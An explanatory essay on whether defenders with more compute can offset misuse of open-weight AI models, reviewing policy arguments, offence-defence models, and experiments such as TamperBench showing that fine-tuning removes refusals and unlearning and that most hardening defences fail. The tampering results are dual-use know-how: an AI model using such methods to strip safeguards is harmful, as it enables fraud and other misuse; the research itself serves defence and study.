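# Counter-training: can defenders with more compute retrain open AI models to offset their misuse?

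## The proposal and what it assumes

Counter-training means training an AI model to offset the misuse of one that its developer has already published. The idea belongs to the debate over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Open publication lets researchers study a model and small firms build on it, but it also lets a fraudster run the model unobserved or retrain it to do what its developer had taught it to refuse. Supporters of open release reply that everyone else gains the same freedom, and that people who want to prevent harm are more numerous and better equipped than those who want to cause it. Counter-training is a specific version of that reply, in which someone with more computing power than the misuser either trains the published model to be safer (safety retraining) or trains a separate model to detect, block or repair the harm (a defensive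 model).

### Weights, training and release

A language model turns one text into another through a long series of calculations governed by numbers called weights. Large models have billions of weights, which are set automatically during training. The model produces an output, a program measures how far it is from the desired one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Anyone with the file of final weights and software to run it has the model.

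Developers train AI models in stages, starting with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound during this stage. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

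Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. For instance, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The developer shows it such requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. This mostly changes how the model responds, and much of the knowledge from pretraining stays in the weights.

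Almost no one could afford counter-training if fine-tuning were not much cheaper than pretraining. In a July 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that customising an existing model typically takes far less technical knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one, and that the gap would probably widen. Attackers benefit from the same savings because they also use fine-tuning, only with different training examples. NTIA noted that hostile users can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open model and then distribute the result.

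The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can monitor how customers use the model, ban some of them, and fix the model for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model loses these powers on release and cannot recall the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but others will have saved copies they can share. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown request. NTIA still saw some room for legal action against very large or heavily used models, because the people who run them are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

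The problem with repairs matters more for counter-training than the problem with takedowns. Anyone, including the developer, can publish a safer version of an open-weight model, but they cannot make users switch to it, and the original remains available.

Open-weight models are also not far behind the frontier. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. This research agenda had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. If the gap holds, models as capable as today's strongest closed ones will be available to download within about a year.

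### How the argument developed

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was answering a proposal to set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps to license their development. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee must confine the public to a narrow, supervised interface. He expected that the few people with full access would then hold a large advantage over everyone else, and that others would steal the weights or train their own models to catch up. Howard thought it safer to give everyone the full model, because "most people are not Bad Guys" and would use it "to create, and to protect". In his view, protection comes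 from the number and variety of defenders, and he imagined the leading academics in computer security, bioweapons and social engineering all working on threats with AI's help and publishing what they found.

Howard counted fine-tuning and the direct study of weights among the benefits of full access, so retraining is among the things he wanted defenders to be able to do. He did not describe anyone retraining a model to counter a misuser, and he conceded that open source is "not a silver bullet". He also did not think that defenders would have more computing power. He argued that limits on training compute (the computing resources used for training) were unenforceable because people around the world could pool their machines, and because gaming hardware had more total computing capacity than AI hardware in 2023. This is hard to reconcile with later versions of the argument, since misusers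 can pool machines too.

The best-known phrase for the argument, "my good AI against your bad AI", comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He used it in an interview with the journalist Billy Perrigo on 26 January 2024, which TIME published that February. Perrigo asked what would happen if AI strengthened attack more than defence. LeCun answered that society should open the technology as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". Later in the interview he compared the good AIs to police or armies, and said that they would be smarter than the bad ones. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which the good AIs would not have in a world of open models.

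LeCun's version depends on the defenders having better AI, but he didn't say where that advantage would come from. If both sides can download the same model, the defenders' AI is smarter only if they train it further, run it with more computing power, or use a newer, unreleased model. LeCun did say in the interview that people around the world would have to help train or fine-tune AI systems, but his reason was the diversity of languages and cultures, not defence.

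Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter in July 2024 alongside a new generation of Meta's Llama models. He distinguished unintended harm, which he thought outside scrutiny would reduce, from deliberate misuse. On misuse, TIME reported, he wrote that if everyone has access to "similar generations of models", governments and institutions with more compute "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". This argument assumes that both sides have equal models, so the defenders' advantage must come entirely from their greater compute. Critics immediately replied that an attacker needs to succeed only once.

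Zuckerberg returned to the point in an essay of 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that law enforcement and the military already have more weapons and intelligence than private citizens, and that with AI the defenders will have "more compute to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". This has a technical basis, because since about 2025 developers have made large gains with systems that use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. An organisation with more chips can also run more copies at once. The same downloaded file can therefore do more for a user with more computing power.

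Zuckerberg also expects defenders to have more advanced models in some cases. He wants AI companies to give governments intermediate checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in training, so that engineers can find and patch weaknesses before the public gets the finished model. This would give defenders a head start rather than more compute. For biological and chemical weapons, he mostly proposes other measures, namely controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials and approving new treatments faster. The Meta essay relies on compute most in its argument about computer security. Zuckerberg's example there is Hugging Face, which had recently used open models to deal with a security incident.

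Other supporters of openness made related arguments in 2026. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* presents open models as a way to give defenders the same class of capabilities that attackers can get. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, drew on the Hugging Face incident when it urged governments to embrace open models. Both arguments are about access to models, so whether they hold doesn't depend on defenders training anything.

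### Using a model and training one

In the older statements too, Howard's academics, LeCun's good AIs and Zuckerberg's well-equipped institutions could all do their work by running models that somebody else had trained. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps security researchers find unknown flaws in software, is an example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Google's claim that Big Sleep directly foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025. That depended on somebody pointing a capable system at the right code before the attackers had finished, which is a separate matter from whether the underlying model had any special training for defence.

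The claim for counter-training is narrower than the one in Zuckerberg's 2026 essay, and it needs more evidence. It requires showing that changing a model's weights prevented harm that the unmodified model, running on the same hardware, would not have prevented. A defender's success with an off-the-shelf model supports the essay but is not evidence for counter-training.

The closest thing to a direct argument for training models as a defence comes from Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, a company whose leading models are closed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quoted him in September as saying that the need for defences against other AI was the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models. Pachocki also warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness. He was talking about new frontier models, so his argument does not support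 the idea that open release is safe because outsiders can retrain the released models.

To distinguish the two forms of counter-training, suppose a developer releases a model that will readily write e-mails in a bank's name asking customers for their passwords.

A university group downloads the model, fine-tunes it on requests for help with fraud paired with refusals, and publishes the result. This process, called safety retraining, helps a company that wants to build a customer service on the model without accidentally helping fraudsters. It may also stop a casual user who picks up the safer copy, but a fraudster who already has the original model can keep using it.

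An e-mail provider instead collects fraudulent messages that the released model wrote, mixes them with genuine mail from banks, and trains a filter to tell them apart. The filter is a defensive model that works whether or not the fraudster cooperates, because it checks his messages before they reach the customer. But the provider can do this only because it runs the mailboxes, and it has to keep retraining the filter as the messages change.

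A test of safety retraining therefore has to cover how the model behaves afterwards and who adopts it. For a defensive model, the relevant measures are how much harm it catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

### What has to be true

Either form can offset misuse only if four conditions all hold for the same harm, so a defender with a vast data centre who acts too late still fails to offset it.

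1. Defenders have more compute than misusers. This is likely if one adds up the chips of governments and large companies and compares them with those of criminals. It is less obvious for a particular defender, such as a small hospital or a poor country, and a hostile state is not short of chips. Owning compute is also different from spending it on defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes known spending on society's resilience to AI as small beside overall investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for protecting societal systems came to at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience, which could change the picture if much of it goes there.

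2. Compute is what limits the defenders. More chips help a defender who has good training examples, skilled staff and the authority to act, and who lacks only the power to train a better model. They do little for one who is waiting for a vaccine trial, or for the owner of an old computer system to install a patch. The size of the defenders' advantage also matters less if the misuser needs hardly any compute in the first place.

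3. Defenders act in time. They have to notice the misuse, gather examples of it, train a model, test it and put it to work, whereas a misuser can start on the day of release. Zuckerberg's plan to share unfinished models with governments is an answer to this problem. It works by letting defenders in before the public, so it relies on a period in which the weights are not yet open.

4. The trained model reaches the place where the harm occurs. For safety retraining, that place is the copy on the misuser's own machine, and nobody can install anything there without his consent. A defensive model needs a checkpoint that the misuse has to pass, such as an inbox, a company network, or the order desk of a firm that makes DNA to specification. Some misuse passes no such point until late. A person who asks a model at home how to make a poison may meet no defender's system until he tries to buy the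 ingredients.

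## Theory: what extra compute can and cannot buy a defender

The argument from compute has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Defenders have more compute than misusers to spend on training and running AI.
2. The extra compute gives them AI that is better at preventing a harm than the misuser's AI is at causing it.
3. Their AI, or whatever it produces, takes effect where the misuser would otherwise do the harm.
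4. Therefore defenders can offset the misuse of a released model.

LeCun and Zuckerberg mostly defended the claim that the good side will have more or better AI. Whether that AI can prevent the harm and reach the places where it is needed are questions for research on the offence-defence balance. This balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending when both sides have the same technology.

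### How much compute a misuser needs

A defender's lead in compute matters less when the attack needs little compute. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on training its largest Llama 2 model, whereas running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents per 750-word prompt. They pointed out that some misusers may need only a few answers, for example to find the one flaw that lets them disrupt critical infrastructure. A defender with a million times as much compute can't make those few answers more expensive. A fraudster who wants to hold conversations with ten million people must pay for much more computing, so a defender with more compute has more of an advantage over him.

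The lead could also shrink if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI. This scenario most concerned Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who chairs the international report on AI safety. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he imagined an improved algorithm that produces a sudden jump in intelligence when scaled up. Zuckerberg raises a similar worry in his Meta essay, about a self-improving AI that gets 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt and outmatches everyone else with a fraction of the world's compute. Neither man was thinking of ordinary criminals, and Bengio's scenario still takes enormous computing resources. The first premise therefore looks safe against fraudsters, but much less so against a hostile state.

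Another problem with relying on well-equipped defenders is that they need the release least. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication most helps people who can use it but could not have produced it themselves. Published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model, so a small hospital and a small gang of fraudsters both gain a lot. A government with its own data centres gains little, because it could train or buy something comparable and would have most of its defensive advantage without the release.

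### The original copy and the order of moves

Retraining an open model for safety doesn't change the copy a misuser already has. If a university publishes a safer version, a fraudster can use whichever of the two is more useful to him, so he is never worse off than before, however much compute the university spent.

Seger and colleagues made the same point, noting that people who want to exploit a model's weaknesses have a reason not to adopt the fixes. They added that many honest users won't adopt them either, because a safety update to a model often takes something away, whereas an update to ordinary software usually makes it work better for the person who installs it. An artist who uses an image generator to make nudes, for instance, would rather keep the old version. Even with ordinary open-source software, developers who build on somebody else's code fail to install patches more often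 than not, sometimes because they don't know their version is out of date and sometimes because the new one doesn't work with the rest of their system.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by building a stronger safeguard into the weights before release. The developer would then have to anticipate every way round it, while a misuser can study the finished model unobserved on his own machine for as long as he likes. Once he finds a way round the safeguard, the developer cannot fix that copy. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), accepted that people abuse closed models too, but argued that attacks on open models are much easier to find and that the developer cannot repair an open model against an attack discovered after release. Extra compute may let the developer build a safeguard that takes more work to remove, and experiments on hardened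 models have measured how much more.

Who holds a defensive model's weights affects whether attackers can adapt to it before they act. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, to study and detect them. When the team discarded every article its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector first trained on many articles filtered this way. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering and post only what passes. If the detector stays on a platform's servers, he can learn about it only by posting, and the platform can retrain it as his articles change. Shevlane and Dafoe took the Grover result as one reason not to make detectors freely available. This complicates the use of counter-training as an argument for openness, since a defensive model may work best if its weights are closed.

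Speed matters as well as order. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026). That is a fair description of repeated attacks. Papadatos, a critic of open release also quoted in the article, considers the claim overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

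### Many attempts and one success

Suppose, using invented figures, that a defence blocks each attempted attack with probability 0.99 and that misusers make 100 independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If extra compute raises the blocking probability to 0.999, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10%. But if the misusers respond by making 1,000 attempts, it returns to about 63%. They can cancel a tenfold cut in the defence's failure rate by trying ten times as often, which may take little effort for someone who runs the model at home.

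How bad this is depends on the harm. If each successful attempt steals some of one bank customer's savings, a defence that blocks 99% of attempts prevents 99% of the losses and should count as a success. If a single success starts an epidemic, the defence should be judged by the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and 63% is disastrously high.

Assuming that attempts are independent understates the risk if a misuser learns from his failures, and overstates it if the police arrest him after his third attempt. Defenders can also add layers. Two defences that each block 99% of attempts and fail independently block 99.99% between them, which lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts to about 1%. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, recommended such layering against hostile AI but were unsure that it would be enough, partly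 because defensive AI has to obey the law and hostile AI does not, and partly because a hostile AI that won decisively in one domain could break the defences in all the others. Layers are also less independent when an attacker designs his attack with all of them in mind.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether attackers or defenders benefit when both put more into a conflict. One of their models is about zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows of and the defenders do not. Let N be the number of flaws in a program, A the number that the attacker has the resources to find, and D the number that the defender has the resources to find. If the two search independently, the expected number of zero days S is:

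S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker's expected number of zero days is the number of flaws he finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero days, because the two sides will have found few of the same flaws. He can expect 25 if each finds 50, 9 if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their model of a ground invasion shows the same pattern, because a small defending army leaves gaps in its line, while a large enough one can hold the whole front.

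The formula can also be used to estimate how much a lead in compute helps. Suppose the defender of this program always finds ten times as many flaws as the attacker. The attacker then has at most 2.5 zero days instead of 25, and has none left after finding ten flaws, because by then the defender has found all 100. This is good support for the argument from compute, at least for software. Garfinkel and Dafoe also showed that the defender gains when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they thought automated tools might make this more common. If so, the defender may benefit when both sides can run the same downloaded model.

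The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. It appears if, among other things, a defender who fully covers a point can stop attacks there and enough investment can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a warship could meet the second condition against missiles, because its interceptors would get in each other's way. In their missile model, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the expected number of hits, and this trend never reverses in the defender's favour. They left attacks with pathogens and attacks that rely on deceiving people, such as phishing, for future work, so we can infer little from their result about two of the main harms that people fear from open-weight models.

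Even for software, the formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch and the owner of each machine has to install it. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a defender with far more compute finds and patches 99% of a program's flaws, but a fifth of the machines that run it never install the patches. An attacker who finds a flaw at random can use it against all of the unpatched machines, and against the others only if it is one of the 1% that the defender missed. On average this exposes 20.8% of machines:

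0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

If the defender uses enough compute to find 99.9% of the flaws, the figure falls only to 20.1%. If instead half of the owners who never installed the patches start installing them, it falls to 10.9%.

A patch can even make things worse for people who haven't installed it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, gives an example from October 2026. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned public security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Security companies have responded by keeping fixes secret for longer. Saini's *AI Openness* (2026) describes schemes that pool the flaws found by AI, develop fixes under embargo, and deliver the fixes to paying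 subscribers or vetted members before the public hears of them.

Defenders already seem to find flaws faster than they fix them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) concluded that that year's frontier models had increased the speed and volume of discovery without speeding up repairs to match. OpenAI's figures for Patch the Planet, its programme for open-source software, are consistent with this. The programme identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, which the projects' maintainers then had to review. Some of the other issues may not have needed a patch, but more compute for the search would mainly have added to the backlog.

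### Software, disease and deception

There may be no single offence-defence balance for AI. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* calls belief in a single balance the most important misconception in the field. It also points out that engineers usually make a technology safer by releasing an early version and learning from its failures, which is hardly possible if the first failure is a catastrophe.

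Extra compute should help defenders most in software. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, noted that cyber conflict is entirely digital, with a tight loop between training an AI and applying it. Finding a flaw and fixing it also draw on the same skill, understanding what the code does. A patch usually takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely, and reaches many users through automatic updates. These features led Shevlane and Dafoe to conclude that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, provided the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. Even in software, though, it isn't settled which side has the advantage. Lohn's review of the literature collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders.

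Shevlane and Dafoe warned against applying the lesson to other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except replacing the locks with ones that had no master key, which someone would have had to do by hand in each building. Knowledge of how to attack may also be useless for defence. For example, the blueprint of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

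Biological harm is more like the example of the locks than that of the software. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Even if a defender's AI designs a promising vaccine in an afternoon, people still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients while the disease spreads. More compute shortens the design stage and perhaps the choice of what to test, but the stages that depend on factories and human volunteers limit how soon patients get the vaccine. The attacker also has to obtain materials, make the agent and release it. Defenders can try to obstruct these physical steps, mostly by means other than training models.

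A defender who can detect a deception still has to warn the person being deceived. Shevlane and Dafoe discussed criminals who used generated speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. A detector might catch the fake, but to use it a telephone company would have to monitor its customers' calls, pay for the computing, and put up with false alarms. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the company carries ten million calls a day, ten of them fake, and that its detector catches every fake but also flags one genuine call in a thousand. Customers would get about 10,000 false warnings a day and ten true ones, and most would soon ignore them. Extra compute could lower the rate of false alarms, but the company would still need permission to monitor the calls.

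Given these difficulties, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Seger and colleagues applied the same framework to highly capable open models and found that the balance also leaned towards offence. Their conclusion was tentative too, because the result depends on the model, the use and what the developer releases. Both papers are several years old. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about GPT-2-class models, and they did not count the economic and scientific benefits of openness.

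### Bengio's objections

Bengio's 2024 essay challenges the claim that good AIs would beat bad ones because there are more good people. His first objection is that a well-meaning owner may not be enough to make an AI behave well, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced system will do what its owner intends. A defender who trains a very powerful model to fight misuse might therefore add to the danger.

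Bengio also denied that the larger side must win. The outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, and attackers can choose the kind of attack that favours them most. His main example was a biological weapon, which somebody could develop in secret and release all at once, so that it spreads exponentially while the defenders are still looking for a cure. He had written in his FAQ that most people's good intentions don't help much, because a few violent or misguided people with access to a very dangerous technology are enough to cause major harm.

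Bengio's biological example is more convincing for the case he had in mind, an AI that wants to eliminate humanity, than for human misusers. He thought armies have seldom used biological weapons because they can't be sure the weapons won't harm them too. Most human attackers, except suicidal ones, have the same reason to hold back. Bengio also conceded that open release was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety in 2024, since it let academics do safety research on models that apparently weren't yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. But he objected to continuing open release as models approach or pass human ability.

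Bengio wanted far more research on safe AI systems for defence, which could detect pathogens, track fraud and strengthen computer security, though he would not rely on them alone. He proposed that neutral international organisations build the most powerful of these systems and keep their weights private. He could therefore accept much of the argument from compute and still oppose open release, because the well-equipped defender he had in mind doesn't need public weights.

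### Physical controls and waiting for a warning

For biology and chemistry, Zuckerberg proposes physical controls and faster approval of treatments, which hardly depend on compute. He favours the controls because he expects materials to be easier to regulate than the spread of knowledge. In the Meta essay, he also questions how large the danger is. People have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so at a significant scale, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

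Unlike safety retraining, physical controls still work when the misuser has the original model. But they have gaps, such as a supplier who doesn't check his customers. The plan to adjust after harm appears will work only if the first cases are small and restricting future releases is enough, since models already downloaded will stay in use.

Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights and doubts that they will last, defended waiting at greater length in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He argued that society resists preparing for a threat but reacts strongly once the harm has begun. Criminals using open models might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, but governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He thought bioterrorism would probably follow the same course. He noted that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's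 list killed no one, and argued that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The government would therefore panic early, after something like an anthrax campaign that killed two people instead of one.

Alexander himself raised the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He answered that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that the hacking would get people's attention anyway. That answer is a guess about politics, and it gives up on offsetting the misuse and relies on a later ban, though Alexander was willing to let the defenders of open weights try to prove him wrong.

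### A head start for defenders

Alexander's separate reply to the risk of AI takeover was that closed models lead the best open ones by about six months. If the closed models are safe and the open ones turn out to be dangerous, people will have that long to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models. He expected defenders to keep the advantage after that.

The measured lead depends on the skill and the test. Epoch AI found an average lead of four months on its general index from January to May 2026, and in October it found a lead of six to seven months in cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute found that the cyber lead had fallen from between six and ten months to between four and seven, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). The true lead may be longer, because *How far behind are open models*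 (2026) found that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Several proposals would deliberately use this time. Zuckerberg plans to give governments unfinished versions of new models, and suggests that AI companies lend technical staff to help secure critical infrastructure. OpenAI has started a pilot scheme to give defenders its most capable models first, partly because it expects open-weight models with strong cyber skills soon (*Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The company says defenders have two structural advantages: early access and the ability to give AI agents direct access to their own code (*The defender's window is closing*, 2026).

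Such schemes have to decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI acknowledges that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the code's owner or from a thief. R Street's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026) opposes any restriction on access to the leading tools, arguing that the bugs already exist and that defenders protect people by finding and patching them before attackers use them.

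How much a head start helps also depends on what defenders do with it. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compared managed access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. They argued that defenders will waste the time unless somebody sorts the flaws by urgency, turns the findings into something the people responsible can use, and gets the fixes to them. Six months is long enough to patch a browser but may be far too short to replace a waterworks' control system or take a new vaccine through trials.

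The window exists only while the most capable models are closed. If an open-weight developer took the lead and published its weights at once, defenders and misusers would start on the same day. The developer could create its own window through the staged release that Seger and colleagues suggest. It would offer successively larger versions through a monitored service and watch how people misused each one before deciding whether to publish any weights. Seger and colleagues wrote that if the developer had to keep adding safeguards between stages, that would be a solid sign that open release would lead to malicious use, since misusers could easily get around those safeguards once they had the weights.

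## Experiments: does safety training survive retraining, and what does a misuser gain?

Researchers were already testing in 2023 whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, and the results supported Seger and colleagues' pessimism. Later experiments measured how far refusals can fall and how much of the model's general ability remains. It is harder to say what a misuser gains, because a model that never refuses may still lack dangerous knowledge.

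### The 2023 findings

In 2023 several groups took models that refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on a few harmful examples, after which the models mostly complied. Yang, Wang and colleagues reported this in *Shadow Alignment*. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusals too, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own appointment records might therefore make the model more likely to help someone who wants to poison people.

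Unlearning, a later safeguard that trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, was no harder to remove. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. A misuser therefore needs very little compute to undo it.

These studies were hard to compare, and it was hard to tell which models resisted tampering best, because each group chose its own models, kinds of tampering and measure of harm. People who proposed defences did the same, and other researchers later overturned some of their conclusions.

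### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TamperBench*, and presented it that August at KDD, a data-mining conference. They define tampering as any change to a model's weights or internal calculations that can undermine its safeguards, whether or not the person making it intends harm. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of a single Llama-3 model that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

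The team applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. Two imitate a well-meaning user who fine-tunes on harmless material, and six fine-tune the model towards harm. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the model's internal calculations while it runs.

After each change, the team put harmful requests to the model and had another language model grade the answers with StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each combination of model and tampering, the team searched for the highest-scoring version that had lost no more than 10% of its general ability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that originally answered 45% of the questions correctly could therefore drop to no lower than 40.5%.

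All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst scores of 0.86 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the malicious kinds of tampering.

The different kinds of malicious fine-tuning were similarly effective. The most effective kind averaged 0.84 across the models and gave the highest score for 14 of them, while the least effective averaged 0.76. Blocking only the most effective kind would therefore achieve little. Disturbing the internal calculations had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The team searched for the most harmful result within each kind, as a diligent attacker would, so a careless misuser would probably do worse.

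Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores with little loss of ability, which agrees with the 2023 finding, but it raised them less than malicious tampering did. The undefended Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of tampering and 0.85 after the malicious kinds.

### Post-training and size

Developers usually publish a model in two versions: a base version, which has had only pretraining, and a post-trained version, which has also learned to follow instructions and, in many cases, to refuse harmful requests. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained version resisted tampering slightly better, as one might expect given its additional safety training. At 4 billion weights, the post-trained version averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering and the base version 0.84, and their worst scores were 0.85 and 0.89. Hossain and colleagues saw similar patterns at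 three other sizes.

The Llama-3 family showed the opposite effect. After tampering, the post-trained versions were typically more harmful than the base versions, most noticeably at 1 billion weights and only very slightly at 3 and 8 billion. The difference seems to come from answer quality, which is part of the harmfulness score. Both versions of Llama-3 refused about equally often, but the post-trained one gave better answers to harmful requests. The post-trained Qwen3 models, by contrast, refused more often and gave poorer answers than their base versions. Post-training can therefore make a tampered model more useful to a misuser, because it teaches the model to be a good assistant as well as to refuse.

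A model's starting point also matters. Before tampering, the post-trained version of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model scored 0.64 and the base version scored 0.31. The team attributed the difference mainly to the base version being bad at following instructions. A misuser had less to remove from the post-trained version, and tampering raised its score to 0.90.

Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test with fewer kinds of tampering. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, a Llama-3 model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 and its 8-billion counterpart 0.83, where higher scores are less safe. Qwen3 scored 0.86 at 32 billion weights and 0.81 at 8 billion. The two Qwen3 models scored almost the same, 0.88 and 0.89, after a different kind of tampering. Two large models are too few to establish a trend, and today's leading open-weight models are larger still.

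### The hardened versions

The training for the five hardened versions of Llama-3 had, broadly, simulated attacks or disrupted the internal patterns that lead to harmful answers. These defences generally failed. One, called CRL, helped when the later fine-tuning was harmless, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious fine-tuning stayed at 0.85.

TAR did better against deliberate tampering, lowering the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the TAR version answered only 18% of the general-ability questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but a grader that allowed for this still marked only 24% correct. The 10% condition applies to the ability a model has just before tampering, so the lower harmfulness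 score describes a model that was already much weaker. A developer who released only this version would have given honest users a far less useful model in exchange for a modest gain in safety.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to two versions of Llama-3 and one of Qwen3, producing another 21 models. Four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on the post-trained Llama-3 and on Qwen3. Two others cut the Llama models' general ability from around 40% to below 10%, yet harmfulness after tampering stayed at 0.70 or higher. For one of these two, the lost ability may be due more to the training data or settings than to the method, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of the three models and had no effect on the other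 two.

The team also tuned two of the defences against a much weaker form of tampering and found some protection. One defence, Booster, cut Qwen3's score after the weak tampering from 0.56 to 0.07, but left a Llama-3 base model at 0.41. Under full-strength tampering, every score was at least 0.82. A tuned defence might stop someone who makes a half-hearted attempt or weakens a model by accident, but a determined misuser would still succeed.

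### Willingness and ability

Someone who wants to do harm needs a model that is both willing to try to answer a harmful request and able to give a useful answer. Safety training mostly lowers willingness, and tampering restores it. A test of refusals may be weak evidence of ability.

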